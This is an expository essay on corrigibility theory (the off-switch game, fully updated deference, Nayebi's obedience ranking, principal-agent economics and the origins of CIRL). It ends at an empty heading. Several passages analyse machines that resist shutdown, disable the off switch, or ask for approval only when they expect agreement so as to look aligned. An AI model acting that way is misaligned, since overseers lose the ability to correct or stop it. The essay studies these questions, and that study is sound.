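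All five numbers are the robot's own beliefs. Missing features lead it to overestimate how often she blocks good actions, since it can't see why she objected. A sign error can make it believe that no action is harmful, and so that she has nothing to prevent.

### When nothing is left to learn

Even a robot with a sound model might stop deferring, because it has less reason to ask as it learns more. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the problem of fully updated deference. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell.

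In a simplified version, a machine thinks people want either red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability, and place no value on the other product. If it makes either one, or half of each, it expects to achieve half the possible value. If people switch it off, they will pursue their own goals and achieve some fraction c of the possible value, so being switched off is better whenever c is above one half. If the machine had a thousand equally likely theories of what people want, c would need to exceed only 0.001. So far, uncertainty seems to make the machine very willing to stop.

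But the machine could instead resist shutdown, find out which product people want, and then make it. This yields nearly all the possible value, so it beats being switched off unless people would do almost as well on their own. The machine has a reason to resist even before it learns what people want, because it can foresee that it will learn this.

Russell replied that the example depends on the machine starting with a belief that gives no probability to what people really want. If the machine's final estimate were off by a tenth of a percent, people would probably still be far better off than they would be through their own efforts. He also noted that "keep observing" is an action the machine could announce. Nobody will object if observing is harmless, and if it isn't, the machine should wait for permission.

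Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when it expects no further useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. Its average estimate could then be far from human values. He added that if somebody found a perfect rule for learning values, the result would be a machine nobody needed to stop, which is different from one that lets people stop it. The blog post concludes that the dispute is about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model that no evidence would correct.

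Filan put a similar argument to Hadfield-Menell, who gave three answers. First, human preferences may drift, so there is always new evidence to learn from. Second, if the designers set up the inference correctly and no uncertainty remains, nobody needs an off switch. Third, it is probably a mistake to build systems that become fully rational optimizers in the limit.

Drift in the owner's preferences can make the robot in the garage defer even if it was once certain that the boxes were junk. If there is a 5 percent chance that she has since become attached to them, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting for a rational owner is worth 9.5, so the robot asks. It will stop asking if she errs more than about 10 percent of the time. Drift also gives the robot a reason to find out what she now wants, but if it can do that without letting her control the switch, Yudkowsky's objection applies again.

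Hadfield-Menell's second answer is correct for a machine that has learned the right thing. The robots in the obedience simulations all disobeyed more as they learned, which was an improvement if they had complete features but could be a loss if some were missing. People would want an off switch because they can't tell which kind of robot they have.

### Private information on both sides

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops this assumption. In one example, an assistant has obtained code to delete files from a user's computer. The user knows whether she runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0.

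| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 expects an average payoff of −1 and refuses, while a user with version 2.0 expects an average of +2 and approves. The code then runs in two of the four cases, and the average payoff over all four is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code yields 3 or −1. When the assistant asks, the user can infer that the code is modern, so she refuses if she has version 1.0, which yields 0, and approves if she has version 2.0, which yields 5. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other pair of policies does better. Both players are rational and want the same thing, yet the assistant should sometimes act without asking her.

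The assistant can always defer without loss if the user knows everything it knows, which is the original result in a more general form. If the assistant knows everything the user knows, it never needs to ask. Between these extremes, deference does not rise steadily as the user learns more.

A variant with three versions of the operating system shows why. Again, every combination is equally likely:

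| | Code type A | Code type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of her version number, the assistant should always ask. She approves with version 2 and refuses with version 1, so the average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If she sees the full number, always asking would yield 7/6, because she would also approve with version 1.1. But running type A without asking and asking only about type B yields (1 − 2 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 3)/6 = 8/6. Giving the user more information therefore makes both players better off, but the assistant asks her less often.

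Communication can have the same effect. In a constructed case, allowing the assistant one extra message changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking. With enough messages to report everything it knows, the assistant can go back to always deferring. In the file-deletion game, it would only have to tell the user the type of code, and she would approve the two good combinations and refuse the others, for an average of 2.

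These examples do not show that the assistant harms anyone, since by definition its policy earns the most for both players. Its behavior is a worry only if the payoff leaves out something people care about, such as keeping control. The researchers make this point and add that nobody knows how often such situations arise in practice.

### Putting obedience first

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks obedience first, much as Benavoli and colleagues suggested for shutdown instructions. The agent has five separate utility functions that reward, in order of priority, waiting for the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. It maximizes their weighted sum, and large gaps between the weights enforce the order.

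For instance, suppose the task payoff lies between −5 and 5 with a weight of 1, and deference has a weight of 23. Waiting scores +1 for deference and acting alone scores −1, so acting alone loses 46 points on deference and gains at most 10 on the task. The agent therefore waits, regardless of what it or the human knows and how often the human errs. Nayebi proved that, with suitable weights, the agent also keeps the switch working and tells the truth.

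In the file-deletion game, an assistant that had to wait without speaking would earn 1 instead of 1.75. Nayebi's agent can also send a message, and among true messages it prefers whichever helps the task most. It would therefore report the type of code and then wait, which earns 2. Obedience doesn't reduce the payoff here, provided the agent's messages can express what it knows.

Nayebi also shows that obedience and benefit are logically independent, since an agent can obey perfectly while people direct it to do harm. His guarantee of a net benefit doesn't cover the toddler in the self-driving car, because it assumes a vigilant human, who switches the agent off whenever she should expect its action to do more harm than stopping.

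A weightier assumption is that the agent learns accurately. Nayebi extends his results to agents that learn approximate versions of the five functions, and the chance of failure is then at most proportional to the error. For a single decision, that error is the largest one in any possible situation, including situations that never came up in training, so it must be small everywhere for the limit to be useful. Carey's sign error would violate this condition completely if it affected the deference function. Nayebi describes what remains as the ordinary machine-learning problem of gathering enough data and generalizing from it. The same problem makes reward functions hard to learn, though it may be easier for "wait when asked" than for everything people value. Nayebi also proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent that someone has tampered with will ever disobey.

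### More than one human

Machines often serve several people who disagree. In 2020 Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Russell, defined the multi-principal assistance game, in which one robot tries to maximize the sum of several people's payoffs. Each person first acts for herself, and the robot learns people's preferences by watching them.

When the robot serves several humans, each may want to mislead it in her own favor, which a single human has no reason to do. This is a problem from voting theory. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if a voting rule can produce three or more outcomes and is not a dictatorship, somebody will sometimes do better by voting strategically.

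Suppose five colleagues make their own drinks for some rounds, and then a robot makes one drink for everyone, whichever was made most often. Two make tea and two make juice. The fifth, Ann, values coffee at 10, tea at 6 and juice at 0. If she makes coffee, tea and juice tie, the robot picks between them at random, and she gets 3 on average. If she makes tea, the robot makes tea and she gets 6. Making tea therefore gains her 3 in each of the robot's rounds, but she loses 4 in each of her own by drinking tea instead of coffee. So she will honestly make coffee if people make their own drinks in more than three rounds out of seven.

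Fickinger and colleagues proved that if people earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own work, honest behavior is each person's best choice, whatever the others do. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out because a demonstration, unlike a vote, directly affects the person's own reward. The condition becomes harder to meet as machines do more of the work.

The off switch also becomes ambiguous when a robot serves several principals. If clearing out the garage is worth −6 to the owner and +4 to each of three neighbors, the total is +6. The owner will press the switch, and a robot that maximizes the total will treat the press as a mistake.

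### Who should decide? Four economic models

Economists studied the right to decide long before anyone modeled an off switch. In 1951 Herbert Simon asked why workers sign employment contracts, which let an employer choose their tasks later, instead of contracts for specific work. Suppose an employer will need one of two jobs, A or B, with equal probability. The right job will be worth 10 to her and the other nothing. The unpleasantness to the worker counts as 2 for job A and 3 for job B. On average, a contract for job A yields 5 − 2 = 3, while a contract that lets her choose once she knows which job she needs yields 10 − 2.5 = 7.5.

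Because she pays the same wage either way, she will order job B whenever she needs it, however much he hates it. If B cost him 12, leaving the choice to her would yield 10 − 7 = 3, no better than the fixed contract. Workers therefore accept orders only within limits. A robot that minds no task needs no such limits, and Simon's reasoning then leads to the same conclusion as the off-switch game, that the choice should be left to whoever will know more.

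In Simon's model, the boss learns more than the subordinate. In the late 1970s Holmström studied the opposite case, in which a boss decides how much freedom to give a better-informed subordinate. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied how much such a subordinate would reveal if the boss asked for advice and then made the decision herself.

A single example covers both. The right budget for a department is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 million, and only the department head knows it. He always wants some fixed amount more than the right figure. The director's loss is the square of the gap between the actual budget and the right one:

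| What the director does | Head wants no extra | Head wants 0.1 extra | Head wants 0.3 extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets 0.5 without asking | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Asks for advice, then decides | 0 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Lets him decide | 0 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Lets him decide up to a ceiling | 0 | 0.009 | 0.054 |

When the head wants 0.1 more than the right budget, the director can't trust an exact figure from him, because he would inflate it. He can credibly tell her only whether the right budget is below or above 0.3, and she then sets 0.15 or 0.65. Letting him decide is better than asking him, because his small bias does less damage than his vague advice. When he wants 0.3 more, nothing he tells her is credible, and letting him choose freely is worse than having her guess. In both cases, the best arrangement is to let him choose any budget up to a ceiling, which is 0.9 in the first case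 and 0.7 in the second.

An assistance game belongs in the first column, where it makes no difference who decides as long as the informed party can communicate everything it knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, which takes its model of costless messages from Crawford and Sobel, reaches the same conclusion about an assistant that can send enough different messages. In both settings the informed party should sometimes decide alone, but for different reasons. The department head's advice is vague because his boss has reason to distrust it, while the file-deletion assistant is perfectly trustworthy but has no way to say "legacy."

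If a trained model has aims of its own, it belongs in one of the other columns, and the economics becomes more useful. Holmström's remedy was to restrict what a subordinate may do instead of trusting him to ask, and Carey's shutdown module and Nayebi's ranking do something similar. But to set a ceiling on the subordinate's choices, the director has to know the size of his bias. If she expects a bias of 0.1 and sets the ceiling at 0.9, but the true bias is 0.5, her loss is 0.142, which is worse than guessing. The designer of a robot with an undetected sign error has the same problem, because he doesn't know how far the robot's aims differ from his own.

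In 1997 Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever knows enough to make the choice. In their model, a boss and an employee each try to find the best project. Suppose the boss has the right to decide but finds the best project only 20 percent of the time. Otherwise, she approves whatever the employee recommends, as long as their interests are close enough. If the employee gains 1 from a successful recommendation and loses e²/2 in effort to find the best project with probability e, he chooses e = 0.8. The boss then makes an informed choice 20 percent of the time, approves his recommendation 64 percent of the time, and has nothing to choose from in the remaining 16 percent. People who approve an AI system's proposals without understanding them likewise have formal authority without much real authority.

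Closer supervision can also backfire in this model. If the boss finds a good project herself half the time, she overrules the employee more often, so he tries less hard and e falls to 0.5. The chance that either of them finds a good project drops from 84 to 75 percent. A better-informed user can similarly lead an assistant to ask less, but the assistant does so because it is coordinating with someone who wants the same thing, not because it has lost motivation.

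Aghion and Tirole came closest to the off-switch result. In their model, an employee who has the right to decide but doesn't know which project is good follows an informed boss whose interests are close to his own. The garage robot waits for the same reason. Aghion and Tirole did not consider an agent that is uncertain of its own goal and learns it by watching the person it serves.

None of these economists needed to ask whether the agent would respect the principal's right to decide. An employer can dismiss a worker who refuses orders, and a director can withhold money from a department. In Aghion and Tirole's model, formal authority comes from a contract that both sides keep. The off-switch game removes this guarantee by letting the robot disable the switch, so the human's authority lasts only as long as the robot's calculation favors deferring. Carey's module is an attempt to restore an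 outside guarantee.

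## Which ideas came from economics: the documentary record

Some of the economists' conclusions about who should decide match the Berkeley group's. That doesn't prove borrowing, because two groups working on similar problems can reach the same answer independently. The papers, and what Hadfield-Menell later said about writing them, are better evidence of where the ideas came from.

An analogy can supply a problem, a formalism, a result or a vocabulary. Suppose a hospital manager compares patients waiting for scans to cars at a busy junction. She might then notice a problem she had overlooked, that patients arrive in bunches. She might borrow a formalism, using a traffic engineer's equations to describe the waiting room. She might borrow a proven result, such as the finding that average waits rise very steeply as a scanner nears full use. Or she might borrow only a word and start calling the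 backlog "congestion."

Each kind of borrowing leaves evidence in a different part of a paper. If researchers took a problem from economics, they should mention economists where they explain why they did the work. A borrowed formalism should appear in the definitions, and a borrowed result in the proofs. Borrowed vocabulary is the weakest evidence, because an author can add it after finishing everything else.

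### The problem

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* opens with a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that people who use a machine they can't interfere with had better be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want. It then gives the examples of King Midas and a vacuum robot that dumps out dirt. Finally, the introduction presents the new game as a way to fix two flaws in inverse reinforcement learning.

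The review of related work discusses economics in two paragraphs, after inverse reinforcement learning and research on optimal teaching (how to choose the examples that best train a learner). The researchers observe that misaligned incentives also occur among people and cite three works: Steven Kerr's 1975 article on organizations that reward one thing while hoping for another, a 1976 paper on the theory of the firm by Michael Jensen and William Meckling, and a survey by Robert Gibbons. They then explain that AI differs because a machine has no desires of its own. They present economists as having encountered a similar problem elsewhere, and nothing suggests that economists brought it to the group's attention.

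The versions of the paper give economics different weight, however. The first version claims "strong connections" with the principal-agent problem in its introduction, and its review of related work cites Holmström and Milgrom's 1987 and 1991 papers. In the version described above, the introduction doesn't mention economics. The change suggests that the researchers knew some of the main economic work on incentives when they first described the game, and that they didn't think the argument depended on it. It doesn't show that they had abandoned the claim, because authors cut sentences for many reasons, including page limits.

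The introduction to *The Off-Switch Game* mentions no economists either. It starts with a 1951 radio lecture in which Alan Turing imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments." It then cites Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself. It cites a 2015 press article for the opposing view, that a machine would have no reason to resist unless someone programmed it to want to survive. It also cites a debate held in Washington the same year for comments about switching machines off.

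Hadfield-Menell's own account fits this. He told Filan in 2021 that the off-switch paper "came from two places." One was a paper by Soares and colleagues on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Hadfield-Menell's group wanted to translate that paper's ideas into an assistance game. The other was Russell's conversations with fellow AI researchers about existential risk. They kept telling him that anyone could simply turn a dangerous system off. The group thought this missed a fairly obvious point about incentives, and wrote the off-switch paper partly to demonstrate that point mathematically.

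The observation about incentives came from Omohundro, who was writing about AI, although economists also use the word "incentive" constantly. Judging by the papers and the interview, the Berkeley group got its problem from AI researchers and from arguments with them.

### The formalism

The definitions in the 2016 papers come mostly from computer science, and in several cases from the inventors' own earlier work. Russell had proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998 and developed it with Andrew Ng in 2000. Pieter Abbeel had worked with Ng on apprenticeship learning, which CIRL recasts as a game. Anca Dragan had studied how a robot can move so that an onlooker understands its intent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken their method for generating instructive demonstrations to that kind of work, because both choose actions by predicting what an observer will infer.

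Hadfield-Menell similarly told Filan that the group started from the Markov decision process and tried to change it as little as possible, adding a second player who doesn't know the reward. The formal definition is therefore a Markov game with identical payoffs, without the wage and participation constraint of the economists' models.

One way to judge how much the CIRL paper owes to a source is to check which results depend on it. Every theorem and experiment would be unchanged without the two paragraphs on principal-agent models and the words "principal" and "agent" in the definition. Without inverse reinforcement learning, the simulated robot would have no way to interpret a demonstration, and the theorem about expert demonstrations would have nothing to refute. Without the coordinator technique of Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, the proof that the game reduces to an ordinary POMDP would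 need another method.

The off-switch paper also shows how its model developed from earlier work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that they follow the template of CIRL, and they recast the problem studied by Soares and colleagues as a variant of their own game in which the human presses the switch at random. In the off-switch game, she instead chooses according to what the action is worth to her. The idea of uncertain goals had a precedent in AI. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit Daniel Dewey with proposing, in 2011, an agent that learns an uncertain utility function.

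Economics may have influenced CIRL indirectly. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues classify the coordinator technique, the most important technical tool in the CIRL paper, as part of team decision theory. If they are right, the technique derives partly from the work of economists and reached CIRL through control theory. But that would not make principal-agent economics the source, and the CIRL paper cites neither Marschak nor Radner.

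Expected utility maximization was a more diffuse influence. Economists use it, and AI researchers had for decades used it to model intelligent behavior. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell describes the study of rational decision making and utility maximization as a major step in the history of AI, because it let designers specify a goal and leave the choice of actions to an algorithm. CIRL builds on this approach, as does nearly everything else in reinforcement learning.

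### The results

None of the theorems in the two papers uses a theorem about principals and agents. In the CIRL paper, the reduction to a POMDP relies on control theory, and the claim that the robot should act on its average estimate of θ extends a result by the computer scientists Ramachandran and Amir. The proof that expert demonstration can be a poor choice solves the office-supplies example. The off-switch theorems need only a comparison of payoffs and a fact about normal distributions.

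The main off-switch result most closely resembles the theorem on the value of information, which comes from decision theory and requires only one decision-maker. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite no source for the theorem, presumably because they expected readers to know it.

The off-switch paper does not cite Aghion and Tirole's model of authority, which comes closest to its result and which a group that had started from economics would probably have cited. It does cite a 2009 article by Tirole on incomplete contracts. Its subsection on principal-agent models, where the paper with Aghion would have fitted, also omits Simon's work on employment and Holmström's on delegation.

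The economic result that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues come closest to using is from George Baker's 2002 study of an employee paid according to an inaccurate measure of performance. Baker found that the employer should weaken the incentive as the measure diverges further from profit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "somewhat relevant" but don't develop it. They could have asked whether a robot should likewise pursue an unreliable reward less vigorously, but they studied how uncertain it should be.

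Later work did borrow established results. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested extending CIRL to a group of people with competing aims, in a way "akin to mechanism design," the branch of economics that devises rules under which self-interested people produce a desired outcome. In 2020 Fickinger and colleagues did so, using Gibbard's theorem to learn something about their own model. However, the theorem is about voting, and it was applied only after the basic game existed.

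### The vocabulary

Principal-agent theory did supply some of the vocabulary of CIRL. The formal definition describes a game between "a human or principal" and "a robot or agent," and refers to them as H and R from then on. The word "agent" was awkward because AI researchers use it for anything that acts. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quoted Ng and Russell's definition of inverse reinforcement learning, they inserted "[actor]," most likely in place of "agent." Readers would have taken "agent" to mean the robot, but the passage is about the person the robot watches.

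The economic share of the published work then grew, though the figures are only a rough guide. Works by Kerr, a management scholar, count as economics here:

| Work | Where economics appears | How much |
|---|---|---|
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) | Last of three topics in related work | 3 of 26 works cited |
| *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) | Last of three topics in related work | 4 of 15 works cited |
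| Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) | Throughout, as the subject of the paper | Most of the argument |
| Hadfield-Menell's thesis (2021) | In the title, and first of eleven topics in related work | About 4 of the chapter's 12 pages |

"The Off-Switch Game" already says that its game "can be viewed as" a type of principal-agent interaction, and it compares the difficulty of writing a reward function to the difficulty of writing a complete contract. Hadfield-Menell developed the comparison with Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, in their 2018 paper. The assistance game and the off-switch game were about two years old by then, so the 2018 paper can explain how he came to interpret them but not how the group came to build them.

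By 2021 the economic terms were more prominent. Hadfield-Menell's thesis argues that "incomplete or incorrect incentives" create an alignment problem between a system and its principals, a claim that would be hard to state without contract theory. Its first chapter uses Kerr's article, which had earlier been cited in a review of related work, to help explain why systems exploit badly chosen goals. Even so, Hadfield-Menell uses a comparison from programming to explain why AI designers use incentives at all. A learning algorithm, he writes, is like a compiler, the program that turns human-readable code into instructions a machine can execute. It takes a description of the behavior someone wants, such as a set of labeled pictures, and produces a network that carries it out.

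He went further near the end of the interview with Filan, when asked what had happened since the early papers. He said there was "a very strong argument" that assistance games study AI under the assumptions of incomplete contracting. This is a claim about how to interpret the models, not an account of how he arrived at them.

Later papers, including some from 2026, describe the economic framework as underpinning CIRL. That is fair if it means that the human and the robot are in the roles of principal and agent, and that economics is useful when the robot's payoff is wrong. As history it is mostly mistaken, because the definitions and proofs depend on other sources. But someone who reads the thesis first, and then finds the word "principal" in the 2016 definition, could reasonably conclude that the economic theory had been there from the beginning.

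### What the documents leave open

Published papers are an imperfect record of how people got their ideas. Researchers sometimes cite a neighboring field because reviewers expect it, and sometimes omit an influence because everyone around them takes it for granted. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that one motive for the CIRL paper was the worry that people can tell a machine only so much about what they want, but that this was "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015." If the group left out one motive for that reason, it may have left out others.

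The interview is also limited as evidence, because Hadfield-Menell was recalling work about five years old and is one of four authors. His account of two origins covers only the off-switch paper. Filan asked what CIRL was and why inverse reinforcement learning needed to become cooperative, but not where the game had come from. The documents also don't show when Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield began discussing contracts. Their paper came out in 2018, but the conversations behind it must have started earlier, and any before the summer of 2016 could have influenced the first description of the game.

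These gaps could hide a conversation with an economist that helped someone see the problem, or made it seem worth solving, because such a conversation need not have left any sign in the text. They are much less likely to hide a borrowed formalism or theorem, because anyone can follow the definitions and proofs and see what they use. Early drafts, letters, or recollections from Russell, Abbeel and Dragan might show that economics prompted the work, but would be unlikely to show that the mathematics came from principal-agent theory.

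## Incomplete contracts, multitask incentives and proxy rewards

The inventors of assistance games took little from economics, but two years later Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrowed from it deliberately. They proposed a general way for machines to handle situations nobody planned for. They also drew on an economic result about when an employer should weaken an incentive, which bears on how designers should write rewards. AI researchers have since measured what happens when a system optimizes an imperfect reward too hard, so we can check whether the economics influenced that work.

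### Why contracts have gaps

Suppose a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract looks complete. But a hurricane could destroy the crop, or the peas could arrive rotten, and neither side meant the farmer to deliver in the first case or the buyer to pay in the second. A contract is incomplete if it leaves open what should happen in some circumstances. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collected economists' reasons for such gaps and matched each one with a reason why reward functions go wrong:

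| Why contracts have gaps | Counterpart in reward design |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every circumstance | Designers can't either, so the system has side effects they didn't foresee |
| Thinking through and drafting more terms costs too much | Further engineering costs too much |
| A court could not verify the term, or nobody can describe it clearly | Nobody knows how to make the system learn it |
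| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | The designers plan to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a third party, such as a court, to fill the gap | A third party fills the gap |
| One side gains from the gap | Designers hide information from the system, or the system protects its existing reward |

The first two rows carry over almost unchanged. The third needs some adjustment because no judge is involved between a designer and a program. The designer's obstacle is that no known method can train the system on what she has in mind. The fourth row fits AI development closely, since developers often retrain a model on a revised reward. Unlike a worker, however, a program does not have to agree to the new terms for them to take effect, unless it can resist the change.

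The last two rows are weaker. People can safely leave gaps in a contract because courts already exist to fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield name no such institution for machines, and they leave open whether society should create one.

They concede that strategic reasons don't carry over as obviously, because designers and machines don't bargain over rewards. Economists have in mind someone who knows of a risk but doesn't mention it, because that would reveal what she knows. The nearest example from existing AI is a training technique that hides from a network which setting its data came from, so that what it learns also works in other settings. The designer does this to improve learning, not to outwit anyone. The other entry, a system that withholds information to keep its reward, would be strategic in the economists' sense.

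Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield did find one possible use for the economics of strategic behavior. In 1973 Michael Spence showed that employers can use education to identify able workers, provided that education is harder for less able people. Similarly, a robot loses more by letting a human overrule it if its goals are further from hers, so its willingness to ask for her approval might reveal how well aligned it is. They saw that simply counting requests is a flawed test, because a badly aligned robot could choose to ask only when it expected her to agree.

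### Filling the gaps from norms

Their main proposal concerns what people do in situations their contracts don't cover. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. Later, someone puts a vase of water on its usual path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward function covers only boxes. A person doing the same job, paid only for boxes, would walk around the vase because she expects that breaking it would mean paying for it, losing her job or reputation, or feeling guilty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that her contract contains an implied term about breakages, which comes from the surrounding laws and customs. If she were unsure what it required, she could ask a lawyer.

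Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need the kind of outside support that contracts get from law and social norms. They don't recommend programming a list of norms into the machine, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract. Suppose a robot carrying boxes might break a vase in its path. If the boxes contain supplies for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase. If the vase is sacred and the patients think that breaking it will anger the gods, they care a great deal. The machine would therefore have to predict whether a community would condemn an action in the circumstances, and count that against the action when it chooses. Guilt does something like this for people, and psychologists have found that children come to understand, between the ages of two and three, that rules depend on context.

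A CIRL robot learns one person's preferences, whereas this robot would also avoid actions that person doesn't mind but other people would condemn.

By 2025 the proposal was still mainly a research agenda. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) apply it to large language models in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, a position paper that Gillian Hadfield co-wrote. They treat a model's action and the reward for it as a contract, which they call incomplete because no reward covers every prompt. In one of their examples, an assistant suggests an evening at a bar to someone in a region that prohibits alcohol. They recommend drawing on social norms, welfare economics and contract law, but deliberately leave the technical details to others. They write that the implications of incomplete contracting for language models "remain underexplored."

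They do list existing methods that fit the framework, including collections of social norms for training and Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles. But a method can fit the framework without having been inspired by it. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reached a similar position, that machines should follow standards for their role, by criticizing the idea of preferences.

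Language models have probably made it easier to predict what people will object to, which is half of the proposal. They learn from vast amounts of text in which people praise and condemn one another, so they can usually predict that somebody will mind about a broken vase. The other half is to make the prediction affect how the model acts, which depends on the goals it acquires in training.

### Rewarding A while hoping for B

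Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also recommended a result about jobs with several tasks. Managers already knew this problem well. Kerr's *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995) updated the examples from his 1975 article on it. Universities hope that professors will teach well but reward them almost entirely for research. One insurance company judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting complaints and returned checks. Policyholders complained about underpayments but seldom about overpayments, so new employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

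In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists received $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent. In 1993, 570 of 598 such proceedings ended in a verdict of incapacitation. Kerr attributes this to the fees, although the cases that reach court may mostly be clear ones.

He attributes many of these follies to managers' fascination with objective measures and to the fact that some parts of a job are easier to see than others. He advises managers to find out what the organization currently rewards and then reward what it wants, but this doesn't help when nobody can measure what it wants.

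Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what to do in that case. They started from a dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill pupils for the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her geography classes the answers to a state test to improve her rating.

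Suppose a teacher will gladly work 40 hours a week for a salary, and that preparing pupils for tests tires her as much as teaching them to think. The school values each activity at the square root of the hours she spends on it, so each extra hour is worth less than the last. On a salary she doesn't mind how she divides her time, so she does what the school prefers and spends 20 hours on each. The week is worth √20 + √20 ≈ 8.94 to the school.

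The school then adds a small bonus for test scores. Both activities are still equally tiring, but only test preparation earns her extra money, so she spends all 40 hours on it, and the value of the week falls to √40 = 6.32. She might work longer for a larger bonus, but she would have to work 80 hours to bring the value back to 8.94. The school does best to offer no bonus unless she will work more than 80 hours.

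Usually the tasks compete less completely. Call the amounts of the two tasks t₁ (test preparation) and t₂ (teaching pupils to think), and let the teacher's cost be

½t₁² + ½t₂² + k·t₁·t₂.

Here k, between 0 and 1, measures how much more tiring one task becomes when she does more of the other. She also enjoys teaching, which is worth m to her for each unit of either task. The school gains p₁ and p₂ from a unit of each, and pays her b for each unit of the first, the only one it can measure. She increases each task until another unit is no longer worthwhile to her:

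t₁ + k·t₂ = m + b

t₂ + k·t₁ = m

Suppose a higher b leads her to do one more unit of test preparation. By the second equation, she then does k units less of the other task. The additional unit of test preparation is worth p₁ to the school and costs her b, after allowing for her enjoyment. The lost units cost the school k·p₂, and she hardly notices them, because she had already stopped at the point where a further unit of t₂ was worth nothing to her. Raising b therefore pays until p₁ − b = k·p₂, so the best bonus is

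b = p₁ − k·p₂.

If she dislikes risk, the school divides this by 1 + r·σ²·(1 − k²), where r and σ² are her risk aversion and the noise in the scores, as in the shop example. When k is 0 and p₁ is 1, that gives the shop owner's formula, 1/(1 + r·σ²). With p₁ = 1 and other values of k:

| How much the tasks compete (k) | Best bonus if both tasks are equally valuable | Best bonus if the unmeasured task is twice as valuable | Both equally valuable, and she dislikes risk (r·σ² = 1) |
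|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.17 |

A zero means that a plain salary is best, and a negative figure means that the school should discourage test preparation. The two middle columns assume a teacher who doesn't mind risk, and weak incentives still make sense there. In the shop, they made sense only because the salesperson disliked risk. The argument could therefore also apply to software.

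Holmström and Milgrom considered changing the job as well as the pay. An employer can give the measurable tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another worker with weak ones. It can also restrict activities that compete for a worker's time. Holmström and Milgrom expect a firm to allow a salesperson on commission more personal business during working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission already gives her a reason to return to work.

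On this analysis, a school that pays for attendance and hopes for inspiring lessons may not be making a mistake. Boettger and Greer (1994) made a similar reply to Kerr in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, arguing that organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once.

### Weak incentives for a machine

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that designers often describe several tasks as one. For example, "get coffee" also means not hurting anyone in the break room. A self-driving car should arrive quickly and make room for other drivers, but designers can reward speed far more reliably than courtesy. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers may have to reward speed less than they could, or leave an easily measured goal out of the reward altogether.

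They took another example from George Baker and colleagues. An auto repair shop that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to tell customers that sound parts need replacing. This is worse than the teacher running out of time to teach creative thinking, because the mechanic completes more repairs by lying to customers.

Weakening an incentive means something different for a machine than for an employee. If a program only maximizes one reward function, halving every reward changes nothing, because the best policy stays the same. A salary has no counterpart either, since a program without a reward has no tendency to do useful work. The designer can only weaken one reward relative to something else, such as the reward for courtesy or a penalty for departing from the program's earlier behavior.

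Economists also suggested widening the reward, though how much this helps depends on what the wider reward still omits. One remedy for an incomplete contract is to give the agent ownership of whatever the job affects. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask whether a system that tags photographs for a social network should earn rewards for the network's size and advertising revenue, and lose them for bad publicity. Google's software once labeled pictures of black people as gorillas, which would probably have worsened all these measures.

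### A theorem about what the proxy omits

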